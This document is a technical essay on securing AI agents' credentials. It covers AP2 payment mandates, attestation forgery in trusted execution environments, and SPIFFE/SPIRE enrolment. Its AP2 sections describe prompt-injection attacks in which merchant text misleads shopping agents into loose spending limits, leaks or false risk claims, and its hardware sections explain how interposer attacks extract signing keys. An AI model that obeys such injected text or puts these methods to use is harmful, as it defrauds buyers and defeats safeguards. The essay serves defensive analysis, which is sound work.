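A stolen API key for the customer's workspace would give an attacker far more access than a session token. hi120ki's *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* points out that anyone with such a key can start a session with any vault in the workspace. For example, an employee, Bob, could choose Alice's vault and have an agent read or change her Notion pages without seeing her token. Anthropic warns customers about this when they store a credential. To prevent it, hi120ki recommends letting only administrators use Anthropic's console, and has published a separate interface where employees can register only their own credentials.

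## Payment mandates: the user's device signs, not the agent

A shopping agent spends a person's money, so the shop and the bank need evidence that the person approved the purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, provides this evidence through mandates, which are signed statements of what the buyer has agreed to. The details below come from version 0.2, which *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) dates to April 2026.

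AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. The agent may draft a mandate, but a *trusted surface* must show it to the buyer and get approval. A trusted surface is a screen controlled by ordinary code without a language model, such as one in a phone wallet or browser.

The buyer's device does not always make the signature, because AP2 allows two arrangements. In one, an issuer trusted by shops and banks gives the buyer's wallet a credential, and the wallet signs mandates with the matching private key. In the other, the company that supplies the agent shows the mandate in its app and signs it with its own key, which may be on a server. AP2's worked example uses the company's key.

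The choice matters if someone steals a key. A thief with one buyer's key can forge only that buyer's mandates. If the company's key were stolen, as Microsoft's was, the thief could forge mandates for all the company's customers, although any other fraud checks would still apply.

### Four kinds of mandate

AP2 has a checkout mandate for the shop and a payment mandate for the payment companies. Each can be closed, covering one exact purchase, or open, setting limits for a purchase the agent will choose later. Articles about the 2025 launch, such as PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, use the older names "cart mandate" and "intent mandate".

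| Mandate | Who signs | What it fixes | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed checkout | The buyer's side, or the agent if the buyer is absent | A hash of the cart, which the shop has signed | The shop |
| Closed payment | The same | The same hash, the payee, the amount and the card | The credential provider, the card network and the shop's payment processor |
| Open checkout | The buyer's side | The agent's public key, and any limits on items, quantities and shops | The shop |
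| Open payment | The buyer's side | The agent's public key, a link to the open checkout mandate, and any limits on amount, payees, cards, dates, repeat payments and total budget | The credential provider, the card network and the shop's payment processor |

"The buyer's side" means the wallet or the agent's supplier, depending on the arrangement. The credential provider is the service that holds the buyer's card details and releases a payment token. A verifier has to refuse a mandate that contains a type of limit it does not recognise.

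### A $199 purchase with the buyer present

AP2's example is a pair of sneakers that costs $199. If the buyer is there to approve the final cart, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a description of it: one pair, women's size 9, total $199.
2. The agent selects the buyer's card and drafts the two closed mandates.
3. The trusted surface shows both mandates to the buyer, who approves them with, say, a fingerprint. The wallet or the agent's supplier then signs them.
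4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop confirms that the mandate matches its current cart and asks its payment processor to charge the card.
6. The processor confirms that the token is for this cart, takes $199 and issues a signed receipt. The shop issues another.

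Both mandates contain the same hash:

`checkout_hash = transaction_id = SHA-256(cart signed by the shop)`

If an attacker who controls the agent swaps the cart after the buyer has approved it, the hashes no longer match. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* then requires the shop to refuse, so the attacker cannot buy anything outside the signed cart.

The attacker can still influence which cart the buyer sees. Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, planted malicious instructions in a system with separate agents for shopping, selling, payment processing and credentials. According to Aviv and colleagues, the instructions could change product rankings and make the shopping agent leak the user's data. The mandates did not prevent either, because they protect only the purchase that the agent proposes.

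AP2's designers acknowledge that when the buyer approves the final cart, an ordinary online checkout would often work just as well. Mandates are more useful when the buyer is absent.

### The same purchase with the buyer absent

Suppose the buyer does not want to wait while the agent looks for the sneakers. In AP2's example, the open mandates allow one pair from one named shop for up to $200, and they expire after an hour.

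1. The trusted surface shows these limits, and the buyer approves them and leaves. The wallet or the agent's supplier signs the open mandates.
2. The agent finds the sneakers for $199, and the shop signs the cart.
3. The agent writes closed mandates for this cart and signs them with its own key.
4. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates. It checks the signatures, confirms that the agent's key is the one in the open mandate, looks for the shop on the list of payees, and compares the price with the limits in cents: `0 ≤ 19,900 ≤ 20,000`.
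5. The shop receives the open and closed checkout mandates and checks the item, the quantity and its own name. The payment then continues as before.

The agent does use a signing key here, but the key has only the authority the buyer has delegated to it. This is the kind of handoff Lampson and colleagues described, with spending limits added.

### How much a loose instruction allows

AP2's designers argue that these limits keep the worst-case loss "strictly bounded" even if injected text makes the agent choose badly. This is true if the verifiers enforce the limits, but the bound may be high.

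Suppose an attacker controls the agent and also runs a fraudulent shop that takes payment and ships nothing. The sneakers are worth $199.

| Advance instruction | Worst outcome that passes the checks | Buyer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| These sneakers, from one named honest shop, up to $200 | The sneakers at $200 | $1 |
| These sneakers, from any shop, up to $200 | One payment of $200 to the fraudulent shop | $200 |
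| The same, repeated on demand up to 12 times | 12 payments of $200 | $2,400 |
| The same, with a total budget of $1,000 | Five payments of $200 | $1,000 |

For repeat payments to a fraudulent shop,

`largest loss = min(total budget, number of payments × limit per payment)`

Naming the sneakers does not protect the buyer against the fraudulent shop, because the shop itself checks the items and the credential provider sees only a hash of the cart. A limit on payees is much more useful, because the credential provider checks it. The buyer could also dispute the payment afterwards, using the mandates and receipts as evidence.

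Some preferences are hard to express as limits. In an example from AP2's documentation, a buyer wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. AP2 has limits for prices and item numbers, but none for distance from a stage. Unless the open mandate lists the acceptable seats, a compromised agent could pay a reseller $1,000 for two seats at the back. If those seats normally cost $150 each, the buyer overpays by $700. A shop can require the buyer to return and confirm a vague order, but a dishonest reseller wouldn't.

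Aviv and colleagues demonstrated a similar attack on a system they built themselves. The user asked for a camera costing no more than $50. The merchant falsely stated in its catalogue that the purchase might need authorization for up to $80, and its pricing tool returned a range of $50 to $80 with no payee. The agent copied the range into the open mandate and left out any limit on payees. Part of the agent was supposed to flag such changes, but a careless prompt update had instructed it to accept them if they seemed justified. The user saw the $80 limit, accepted the explanation and approved. The merchant then charged $80, 60% more than the user's original limit.

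The demonstration shows that this chain of errors is possible but does not measure how often it would happen. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface display the exact maximum, warn the buyer if there is no limit on payees, and reject any maximum above the buyer's own limit. That last check works only if the buyer gives the limit directly to the trusted surface, not just to the agent. Like the hash that Sambrook and Sovio's operator stores in advance, the limit must come from a source that the attacker's text cannot influence.

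### Using one mandate several times

Under AP2, an agent may not reuse an open mandate until it receives a receipt showing that the first attempt failed, unless the mandate allows repeat payments. But the agent's own software has to enforce this rule. AP2 allows but does not require credential providers and other payment companies to reject overlapping purchases. An attacker with the agent's key could therefore try to spend the $200 at three fraudulent shops at once, for a total of $600. Aviv and colleagues rate the severity of mandate reuse at 6.3 out of 10 for a single agent and 6.7 for several working together, just below their "high" band.

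Enforcing a total budget also requires someone to track how much has been spent. If a buyer has cards with two credential providers, each may have a record of only its own payments, and AP2 does not explain how they would share a total.

The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the limit for a single payment in whole cents, but its example has a maximum of 100.50. It gives no unit for the budget, but the example budget, 1000.00, looks like dollars. If a wallet wrote a $1,000 budget as 100,000 cents and the credential provider read the number as dollars, the agent could spend $100,000.

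### Where the keys are kept

AP2's strictest rule about key storage requires the company that supplies the agent to make sure the agent cannot read the company's signing key or use it without the trusted surface. But AP2 does not require an HSM, a TPM or a TEE for any key, and it mentions hardware-attested user keys only as a possible future approach.

AP2 suggests, but does not require, that ordinary code check each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's key. That code would act as a trusted kernel if it ran where the agent could not change it. It could enforce the buyer's limits and refuse to sign a second purchase too early. If the agent can read its own key, an attacker can copy the key and keep spending until the open mandates expire. AP2 recommends the shortest practical expiry time but makes the expiry field optional.

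Buyers may also find it hard to cancel an open mandate. AP2 recommends that the shopping agent let them manage their active mandates, but a compromised agent could pretend to cancel one. Cancelling through a separate wallet would be safer, but the AP2 specification doesn't cover that.

### When the screen and the mandate disagree

Even with the buyer's key in a security chip, an attacker who can change what the wallet displays may get the buyer to approve a $15 purchase while the chip signs a mandate for $150.

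AP2's example of a request to a wallet shows how this could happen. The agent writes the request, which contains two objects. One has the text for the confirmation screen, including the shop's name and a price of $150. The other has the mandates, with the amount as 15,000 cents. A compromised agent could change the displayed price to $15 and leave the amount in the mandates unchanged.

The trusted surface is responsible for showing the mandate's content, so a carefully designed wallet would build the screen from the mandate or refuse to sign if the two prices differed. The example includes no such check. The wallet's signature should cover both objects, so investigators might discover the mismatch, but only after the buyer has paid.

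Aviv and colleagues list this threat and a related one, in which the attacker takes over the approval screen and the buyer approves a decoy. They recommend that the trusted surface sign only the exact bytes it displayed. They did not demonstrate either attack or rate either threat as high, so we have little evidence of how easy these attacks would be on a real phone.

How well the trusted surface resists attack depends on where it runs. AP2 lets a company put it in the same application as the shopping agent, as long as no language model controls it. Injected text could not directly change what that surface displays, but an attacker who controlled the application's process probably could. A separate wallet application would be safer if the operating system is secure. If the agent runs on a laptop and the buyer approves purchases on a phone, an attacker who has compromised the laptop must also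 compromise the phone to falsify what the buyer sees there.

### Other attacks and the designers' response

According to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, the Cloud Security Alliance published an analysis of AP2 in October 2025, soon after the protocol launched, using two standard methods for listing threats. Lan and colleagues later studied version 0.1 and found that attackers could reuse a mandate or attach it to a different transaction without detection. Aviv and colleagues judge that version 0.2 addresses some of these problems.

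Their own analysis of version 0.2 lists 48 threats. They rated eight as high and demonstrated all eight in five attacks, including the one on the camera buyer. In another attack, a fraudster with a stolen card ran their own shopping agent. The trusted surface is supposed to collect any risk information included in a payment mandate, but in AP2's sample software the agent could write it. The fraudster's agent reported a low risk and claimed that the cardholder had already passed an extra identity check, so the payment companies skipped that check.

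A third attack sent the agent to a look-alike address with the digit "1" in place of the letter "l". The service there supported only version 0.1, so the purchase lost the newer protection against reuse. The agent can prevent this by accepting only an exact match to the expected address.

None of these attacks required a forged signature. AP2 had no complete public deployment at the time, so Aviv and colleagues could not test whether a bank's other fraud controls would have stopped the payments.

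In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), Jiang, Yu and colleagues looked instead for missing links between the signed messages. They modelled AP2 and three other protocols in Tamarin, a program that searches for message sequences that break a stated rule. They reported ten new problems in AP2 and reproduced two of them in its software library.

One concerned the final cart. A function in the library checks the chain of payment mandates, but it accepted a payment for the wrong cart when the calling program supplied only the hash of the open checkout mandate. It rejected the payment when the program also supplied the hash of the final cart. A developer who relied on the function alone would repeat the mistake of Microsoft's email developers.

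The other problem was how the library identified shops. If a shop on the buyer's list had no identifier, the library compared only names and web addresses, so it accepted a different shop with the same details. AP2 requires an identifier for each shop, but some of its own examples leave it out. Jiang and colleagues note that other payment systems might still detect the substitution.

They reported their findings to the maintainers of all four protocols, and several problems were still being investigated or fixed at publication. According to AP2's documentation, the general defense against attacks on the agent is that verifiers enforce the buyer's limits whatever the agent does. This is a reasonable defense against injected text when the limits are tight, but it does not work if a verifier skips a check or the buyer approves limits that are too broad.

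### The FIDO Alliance takes over AP2

Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce* reports that Google is transferring ownership of AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, which replace passwords. The transfer is meant to keep AP2 from depending on one company's platform, and it leaves AP2's future rules to the alliance.

On 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a new working group on agent authentication and a separate effort on payments. The authentication group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is developing ways for agents to prove their identity and act with delegated authority, and for services to distinguish a person's actions from an agent's. The payments group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is working on how buyers can delegate purchases to agents and how others can verify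 that authority.

The payments group is starting from AP2 and from Verifiable Intent, a compatible framework that Mastercard developed with Google. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes both as contributions for the group to evaluate and develop further. The group could still require hardware key storage, or require payment companies to reject a second use of the same mandate.

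## The 2025 attacks that extracted keys from protected processors

If the FIDO Alliance's payments group does require hardware key storage, the value of that requirement will depend on how well the hardware protects the keys. In September and October 2025, two groups of researchers showed that the TEEs in current server processors do not protect keys from someone with physical access to the machine.

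The WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks all use an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and its memory. WireTap and TEE.fail extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker can buy a server, extract its key and use it to pass off an unprotected computer as a protected one, without touching the victim's machines.

### From the report back to the manufacturer

Suppose a company's registry gives credentials to a trusted kernel only if the kernel runs in an Intel TEE. Intel has two kinds. Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects part of a program, and Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a whole virtual machine. In the "speaks for" notation of Lampson and colleagues, the registry relies on three statements:

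| | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | `Intel says (PCK ⇒ processor P)` | Intel certifies the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which belongs to one processor |
| b | `PCK says (AK ⇒ processor P)` | An Intel program on the processor uses the PCK to certify an attestation key, `AK` |
| c | `AK says "the approved kernel is running, with public key K"` | A second Intel program signs the report, which includes a fresh random number from the registry |

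*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) points out that SGX and TDX both depend on the one program that holds the PCK. Anyone who extracts the PCK can make statement (b) about their own attestation key and then sign any report they like.

AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP. A small security processor on the chip signs the reports, and AMD certifies its key.

Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), which run many AI models, also sign attestation reports with keys that Nvidia certifies. Intel explains that a GPU needs a protected virtual machine on the main processor to form a complete TEE. The virtual machine supplies the evidence needed to trust the GPU and exchanges encrypted data with it. If an attacker can forge the main processor's report, the GPU's report provides much less assurance.

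### Why repeated ciphertext leaks information

When a current server processor encrypts a TEE's memory, the result depends only on the encryption key, the memory address and the data:

`ciphertext = Enc_K(address, data)`

The same data at the same address therefore always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a kernel records each decision to approve or refuse a request at one address, and someone watching the memory traffic sees `9c41`, `9c41`, `e07b`, `9c41`. They cannot decrypt these values, but they can tell that the third decision differed from the others. If they learn by other means that the kernel approved the first request, they know all four decisions.

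Signing software can leak its key in a similar way. It often uses a secret number to choose which values to look up in a table. An observer who can recognise the encrypted values learns parts of that number and may eventually calculate the signing key. Making the code take the same time whatever the secret is does not hide repeated ciphertext.

The standard remedy is to include a counter that changes with every write:

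`ciphertext = Enc_K(address, counter, data)`

Adding a changing value to the encryption makes the same decision look different each time. The SGX version in older personal computers did this, but the processor had to store and protect all those values, which took memory and time. According to Chuang and colleagues, the server version dropped this protection so that SGX could encrypt up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. It also lost the ability to detect whether someone had altered the encrypted data or put back an old copy.

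An attacker can do harm by restoring old data, even without reading it. Suppose a kernel may make only 20 signatures per session and keeps the count in protected memory. An attacker who saved the encrypted count when it was 1 could in principle restore it later, and the kernel would resume counting from 1.

### What the researchers extracted

WireTap and TEE.fail come from overlapping teams, mostly at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM.

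| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | About $50 | Under $1,000 |
| What the interposer does | Reads memory traffic | Redirects memory accesses | Reads memory traffic |
| TEEs affected | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Main result | Attestation keys | Reading and changing protected memory | Attestation keys on Intel, a program's signing keys on AMD |

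The Battering RAM device passes the startup checks because it behaves normally while the machine starts and begins redirecting memory only later (The Hacker News, 2025).

Earlier work put the cost of equipment for watching a server's memory at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts and say a hobbyist could do the same. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which the server's owner already has.

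On Intel machines, the researchers extracted a PCK from a processor with Intel's best security rating, "UpToDate", so even a verifier that requires the latest updates would accept reports forged with that key. An engineer at the blockchain company Ritual writes in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that one forged report passed Intel's standard verification at that rating even though its software measurements were nonsensical. A registry that also checks the measurements would reject that report, but a forger could pass this check by copying an approved program's values.

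The researchers tried their forgeries on several existing systems, many of them blockchain networks that let anyone contribute a server if it can prove that it has a TEE:

- With WireTap, they joined a test version of Secret Network using a forged report, and received a secret that the network shares only with protected machines.
- With TEE.fail, they showed that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.
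- They presented Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed the GPU check while running with no TEE protection.

The BuilderNet attack used a non-production copy. But the test systems presumably relied on the same Intel checks as the live systems, so there is little reason to think the live systems would have rejected the forgeries.

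The Nvidia result did not require a key from the GPU because it used a genuine report from a GPU in another machine. The forged Intel report hid the lack of any connection between the two machines.

On AMD's newest servers, the team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running inside a protected virtual machine. AMD had added a feature called Ciphertext Hiding to stop the host's software from reading encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop an interposer, which reads the traffic directly from the wires. This may be the most worrying result for a company that keeps an agent's signing key in a TEE, because the attacker gets the key itself and doesn't need to forge a report.

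### A fake kernel with valid credentials

AgentKernel leaves hardware attestation to future work. Even if the registry signed an identity card only after checking a report from the kernel's TEE, an attacker who had extracted the PCK from their own server could pass that check with a fake kernel running on an ordinary laptop.

| What the registry checks | Result for the forged report |
|---|---|
| Intel certified the PCK | Passes, because the PCK came from a real Intel processor |
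| The signatures are valid | Passes, because the attacker has the PCK and made the attestation key |
| The processor has the latest updates | Passes if the attacker's server had them |
| The software is the approved kernel | Passes, because the attacker writes the approved measurement into the report |
| The random number is fresh | Passes, because the attacker can sign a new report each time |
| Intel has not revoked the PCK | Passes until Intel learns of the theft |
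| The processor is on a list of machines the company controls | Fails |

If the registry skips the last check, it signs a genuine card for the fake kernel, and other kernels accept the card. The fake kernel can keep its agents' keys in a text file, ignore every limit on their permissions and sign whatever the attacker wants.

AgentKernel's registry also checks the developer and the operator's login, so an outsider would have trouble registering an agent in the company's name. But these checks give little protection against a legitimate business partner whose contract requires it to run the approved kernel.

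A forged report is much more dangerous if the company uses attestation to decide which machines receive the orchestrator's signing key, because the attacker then gets the key and can forge tokens anywhere. The Secret Network test was an attack of this kind.

Central registries also spread the effects of a mistake. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a similar arrangement built on SPIRE, a system that issues identities to programs. One server checks the TEE and issues an identity, which other services trust without checking the TEE themselves. If the server accepts a forged report, every service that relies on the server in effect accepts it too.

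A stolen PCK doesn't reveal keys held on any other machine, so the existing agent keys held by a kernel in a guarded data centre stay secret. The attacker has to persuade someone to issue a new credential or hand over a secret.

### The argument over physical attacks

Intel and AMD both consider these attacks outside the scope of what their products are meant to protect against. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new research does not change the company's position. Intel had taken the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM, citing its 2021 paper on the limits of this kind of memory encryption. It does not plan to give the attacks a CVE number, the standard label for a security vulnerability. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls physical attacks out of scope, and AMD plans no mitigations.

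The security expert Bruce Schneier disagrees. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), he accepts that the attacks need physical access but says "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against."

The manufacturers disclosed the limit in advance, and their position is reasonable for a company that runs its own kernels in a guarded building. But many customers use TEEs so that they don't have to trust whoever runs the machine, and that person usually has physical access to it. Chuang and colleagues found this mismatch in the blockchain networks, where the operator may be a stranger. A registry that accepts agents from other companies would be in the same position.

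Large cloud companies are somewhere in between. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres, and argues that an interposer attack there would be hard to hide. However, the engineer estimates that TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, so the guards have to stop insiders as well as intruders. Microsoft's token-signing service also runs in confidential virtual machines and probably depends similarly on building security.

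### Checking who controls the machine

Ordinary attestation identifies the processor and the software but not the building they are in. Several proposals therefore add a statement from an organisation that controls the machine.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor is a simple example. Each processor has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation report or in the manufacturer's certificate. The company records the identifier when it installs the machine and signs a certificate containing it. A verifier first checks the report in the usual way and then confirms that

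`identifier from the attestation evidence = identifier in the company's certificate`

A thief with a PCK from another server fails this test because Intel's certificate ties that PCK to the other server's processor. Without this test, the registry would have much the same flaw as Microsoft's mail service, which accepted valid signatures from a key with no authority over the account.

The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. If the company sells a machine, it can revoke the certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD.

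| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that controls it | Verifiers have to trust that organisation's physical security |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner | Works only with Intel TEEs |
| AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key | A cloud company registered with AMD | Works only with SEV-SNP, and AMD seems to offer it only to cloud companies |
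| Data Center Execution Assurance | A cloud company, through a TPM | Adds the TPM to the things that must work, and takes longer |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Independent organisations that inspect machines | Needs checks of each machine and a majority vote |

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes Data Center Execution Assurance, which links the TEE's report to a TPM that the cloud company has certified. Sakurai cites delays of about 300 milliseconds for a virtual TPM and 550 for a physical one. These delays would hardly matter when a registry issues a card, but they would add up if verifiers repeated the check at every request.

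Cloud companies differ in what they let customers verify. The Ritual engineer says that Azure's attestation includes a Microsoft signature showing that the machine is in Azure, but that customers cannot fully verify the Microsoft software running underneath their own. Google's ordinary protected virtual machines had no such signature when the engineer wrote, so anyone could run Google's published firmware at home and produce a report that looked as if it came from a Google data centre. Google was reportedly working on a signature. Amazon's Nitro system is the simplest, with a single document signed by Amazon, but it does not encrypt memory and customers have to trust Amazon completely.

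All these methods assume that nobody extracted the key before the organisation took control of the machine. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's user forum, Elod worries that an attacker might have stolen a second-hand processor's keys months or years earlier. Resetting the processor before use can give it a new identity under Intel's ownership scheme, so the old endorsement no longer applies. TEE Anchor seems weaker here because its identifier for Intel processors is meant to be permanent, so a stolen key could still match the company's certificate until Intel revoked it. Sakurai lists resettable identifiers as future work.

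### Restricted membership and revocation

A network can also require more than an attestation report before admitting a machine. WireTap recommends this, and the Ritual engineer found that every network that published a response to the attacks already had further controls on operators or added some. Secret Network, for example, admits machines hosted in Azure automatically but requires a vote or an approved list for others.

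This takes little work for a company that registers only its own agents, since it should already have a list of its machines. It is harder for agents that deal with unfamiliar companies. If each company has to approve every partner's servers individually, attestation no longer lets companies trust one another without prior arrangement.

Revocation helps once someone identifies a stolen key. The TEE.fail researchers built a bot that produced fake reports using a genuine SGX key. In November 2025 Intel updated its revocation lists so that verifiers would reject the bot's reports. Verifiers with old copies of the lists, including the sample program that came with the bot, still accepted them. An attacker who keeps quiet about a stolen key may avoid revocation. The next section covers how to replace a manufacturer's stolen root key.

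### Repairing the memory encryption

Preventing the leak itself requires different hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the encryption in existing processors with an update, and they expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. In September 2026, Sakurai still considered waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic.

Some newer Intel server processors have an optional mode that checks the integrity of encrypted memory. Intel says this adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM that redirect memory accesses. But detecting changes does not stop someone from reading repeated ciphertext, so this mode would not by itself prevent TEE.fail. A full fix would need both integrity checks and encryption that produces different ciphertext on every write.

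Manufacturers sometimes fix physical weaknesses that they classify as out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a physical-access attack on AMD's security processor. AMD could fix that problem in firmware.

### A software attack on AMD's root secret

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026), published in May by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes an attack on AMD's attestation that needs no interposer. The attack extracted the root secret from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. The attacker must fully control the host and be able to change its firmware, which an administrator can often do remotely, and TEEs are supposed to protect against an administrator with this access.

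AMD had tried to limit the damage from bugs in old firmware by giving each firmware version its own attestation key. The processor starts with a secret root seed and hashes it repeatedly. Leaving out some details,

`seed for version v = root seed hashed (255 − v) times`

The seed for version 5 is therefore the root seed hashed 250 times, and the seed for version 6 is the root seed hashed 249 times. An attacker who steals the version 5 seed would have to reverse a hash to get the version 6 seed, which is not feasible. But an attacker with the root seed can calculate the seed for any version, including versions AMD has not yet released.

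Shen and Qin could therefore start with outdated firmware and forge reports for fully updated firmware. AMD told them it saw no need to act because the attack begins with a vulnerability it had already disclosed. This reply seems inconsistent with the purpose of the versioned keys, which is to keep reports from new firmware trustworthy even when old firmware has known flaws.

The attack also weakens proof of location. If an attacker extracts the root seed from a server at home, checking the forged reports against a list of approved processors still reveals the forgery. But a dishonest administrator, or an intruder with the same access, could extract the seed remotely from an approved server, and the forged reports would then carry an approved identifier. As a precaution, a registry could refuse credentials to kernels on Milan processors, since Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on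 that generation.

AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes how malicious host software could make the security processor use outdated data on fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC servers, which could corrupt a protected virtual machine's memory. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a flaw that could let a host administrator undermine a virtual machine's integrity on some products based on Zen 5, the newest AMD server design in the TEE.fail tests. AMD has released or scheduled firmware fixes for the routing flaw. A registry can require the fixed version in every attestation report, but this check works only if nobody has the processor's root seed.

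## Issuing, replacing, revoking and recovering the keys

A registry that stops accepting AMD's Milan processors has to move every agent on them to other machines and give each one a new key. It needs a way to recognise those agents before they have new credentials, and a way to cancel their old credentials. Keeping keys in hardware makes some of this harder, because nobody can copy the keys and so their owner cannot back them up.

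### The first credential

A new agent has to prove its identity to get its first credential, but it has no credential to prove it with. The usual solution is to rely on something that can already identify the agent, such as the cloud provider, a security chip or the operating system. If a company instead put a password in the agent's software image, anyone who could read any copy of the image could enrol an agent.

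SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for naming programs and proving those names. SPIRE, which Sakurai's TEE Anchor design builds on, is software that implements it. A name looks like `spiffe://example.com/deployment-agent`. SPIRE runs a central server and a small helper program on each machine, and issues a first credential roughly like this:

1. The helper proves to the server which machine it is on. In a cloud, it can present a document that the cloud company has signed. On a company's own hardware, it can use a TPM.
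2. The server sends the helper a list of the programs that may run there and how to recognise each one.
3. The deployment agent connects to the helper through a local channel, without a password.
4. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end, then looks up its user account, file hash or container.
5. If these match an entry on the list, the helper creates a key pair, has the server sign a certificate for it, and gives the agent both the certificate and the private key.

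By default the certificate lasts an hour, and the helper replaces it about halfway through.

This removes the shared password, but step 5 puts a private key in the agent's memory, where an attacker who controls the process can copy it. A company can avoid this by having a separate proxy collect the key and make the agent's connections. SPIRE can issue a signed JWT instead of a certificate. The agent then holds no private key, but the JWT is a bearer token.

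An attacker who can edit the list in step 2 can give malware the orchestrator's name without stealing any key, so the company should guard the list as carefully as the server's signing key.

### Copies that share an identity

Suppose a company enrols the deployment agent, takes a snapshot of its virtual machine and starts ten copies. If the key was in memory or on the virtual disk, all ten copies have it. No one can tell them apart in the logs, and revoking the key for one revokes it for all ten.

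Copying can also expose the key itself. ECDSA, a common signature scheme, needs a new secret number `k` for every signature. Two copies that start from the same snapshot may generate the same "random" `k`. If `d` is the private key, `h` the hash of the message and `r` a public number calculated from `k`, then

`s = (h + r × d) / k mod q`

The signature consists of `r` and `s`. Anyone who sees two signatures with the same `k` on different messages can calculate

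`k = (h1 − h2) / (s1 − s2) mod q`

`d = (s1 × k − h1) / r mod q`

With the toy values `q = 11`, `r = 5`, hashes 2 and 6, and signatures 5 and 10, this gives `k = 3` and the private key `d = 7`. Ed25519, which AgentKernel uses, avoids the problem by calculating its secret number from the key and the message.

The simplest precaution is to take the snapshot before enrolment, so that each copy creates its own key. A server can also detect copies by making each renewal credential work only once. If the original and a copy both present the same credential, the reuse shows that a copy exists but not which of the two is genuine, so the server should refuse both until they prove their identity again.

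Even without snapshots, ten instances of one agent run the same program, so SPIRE would normally give them all the same name. But *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and government agencies from the other Five Eyes intelligence partners, recommends that each agent have its own keys or certificates. It also recommends a trusted registry of agents, which operators should regularly compare with those actually running.

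That comparison will find a copy only if the registry lists instances as well as names. A company could add an instance number to each name, as in `spiffe://example.com/deployment-agent/7`, then set access rules by role but log and revoke by instance. The company would still have to decide when an agent becomes a different agent. Someone can resume a saved conversation twice, or give the same program a new model and new instructions, and SPIRE's checks of the process would not detect either.

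### A thousand agents and one slow key

If 1,000 agents each renew a token every five minutes, the issuer has to make

`1,000 / 300 seconds = 3.3 signatures per second`

The TPM that Sambrook and Sovio measured takes 341 milliseconds per signature, or about 2.9 a second, which is too slow for all 1,000 agents. It could serve at most 879, and only if they spaced their requests evenly. If all 1,000 asked at once after an outage, the chip would need 341 seconds to sign their tokens, and the first tokens would expire before it finished.

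Real demand would probably be higher. If agents renew each token halfway through its life to avoid gaps, together they need 6.7 signatures a second. If each agent also needs separate tokens for four services, they need about 27.

A dedicated HSM can make thousands of signatures a second, so speed alone does not rule out signing every token with the root key. But a root key that answers thousands of requests has to be connected to a busy service, where attackers can reach it. It is also the hardest key to replace, because every verifier has a copy of its public half. Issuers therefore usually keep the root key offline and use it to certify an intermediate key, which signs the tokens. In the notation of Lampson and colleagues,

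`Kroot says (Kint ⇒ token issuer, until midnight)`

If the company replaces the intermediate key every day, the root key makes one signature a day and the intermediate key makes 288,000. The release server checks the token against the intermediate key, then checks that key's certificate against the root key. If the company suspects someone has stolen the intermediate key, it can certify a new one without changing the root key on any verifier, but the verifiers also have to reject the old intermediate key.

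Even if the root key is in a vault, the intermediate key still needs protection, because a thief can use it to forge any token it has the authority to sign. The company can limit the damage by using one intermediate key for test machines and another for production, but the release server has to enforce that separation. Microsoft's mail service failed to enforce a similar separation.

The issuer also has to switch to a new signing key at least one token lifetime before the old key's intermediate certificate expires. If tokens last five minutes and the certificate expires at midnight, any token signed with the old key after 23:55 will stop working before its stated expiry.

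### How long an attacker has

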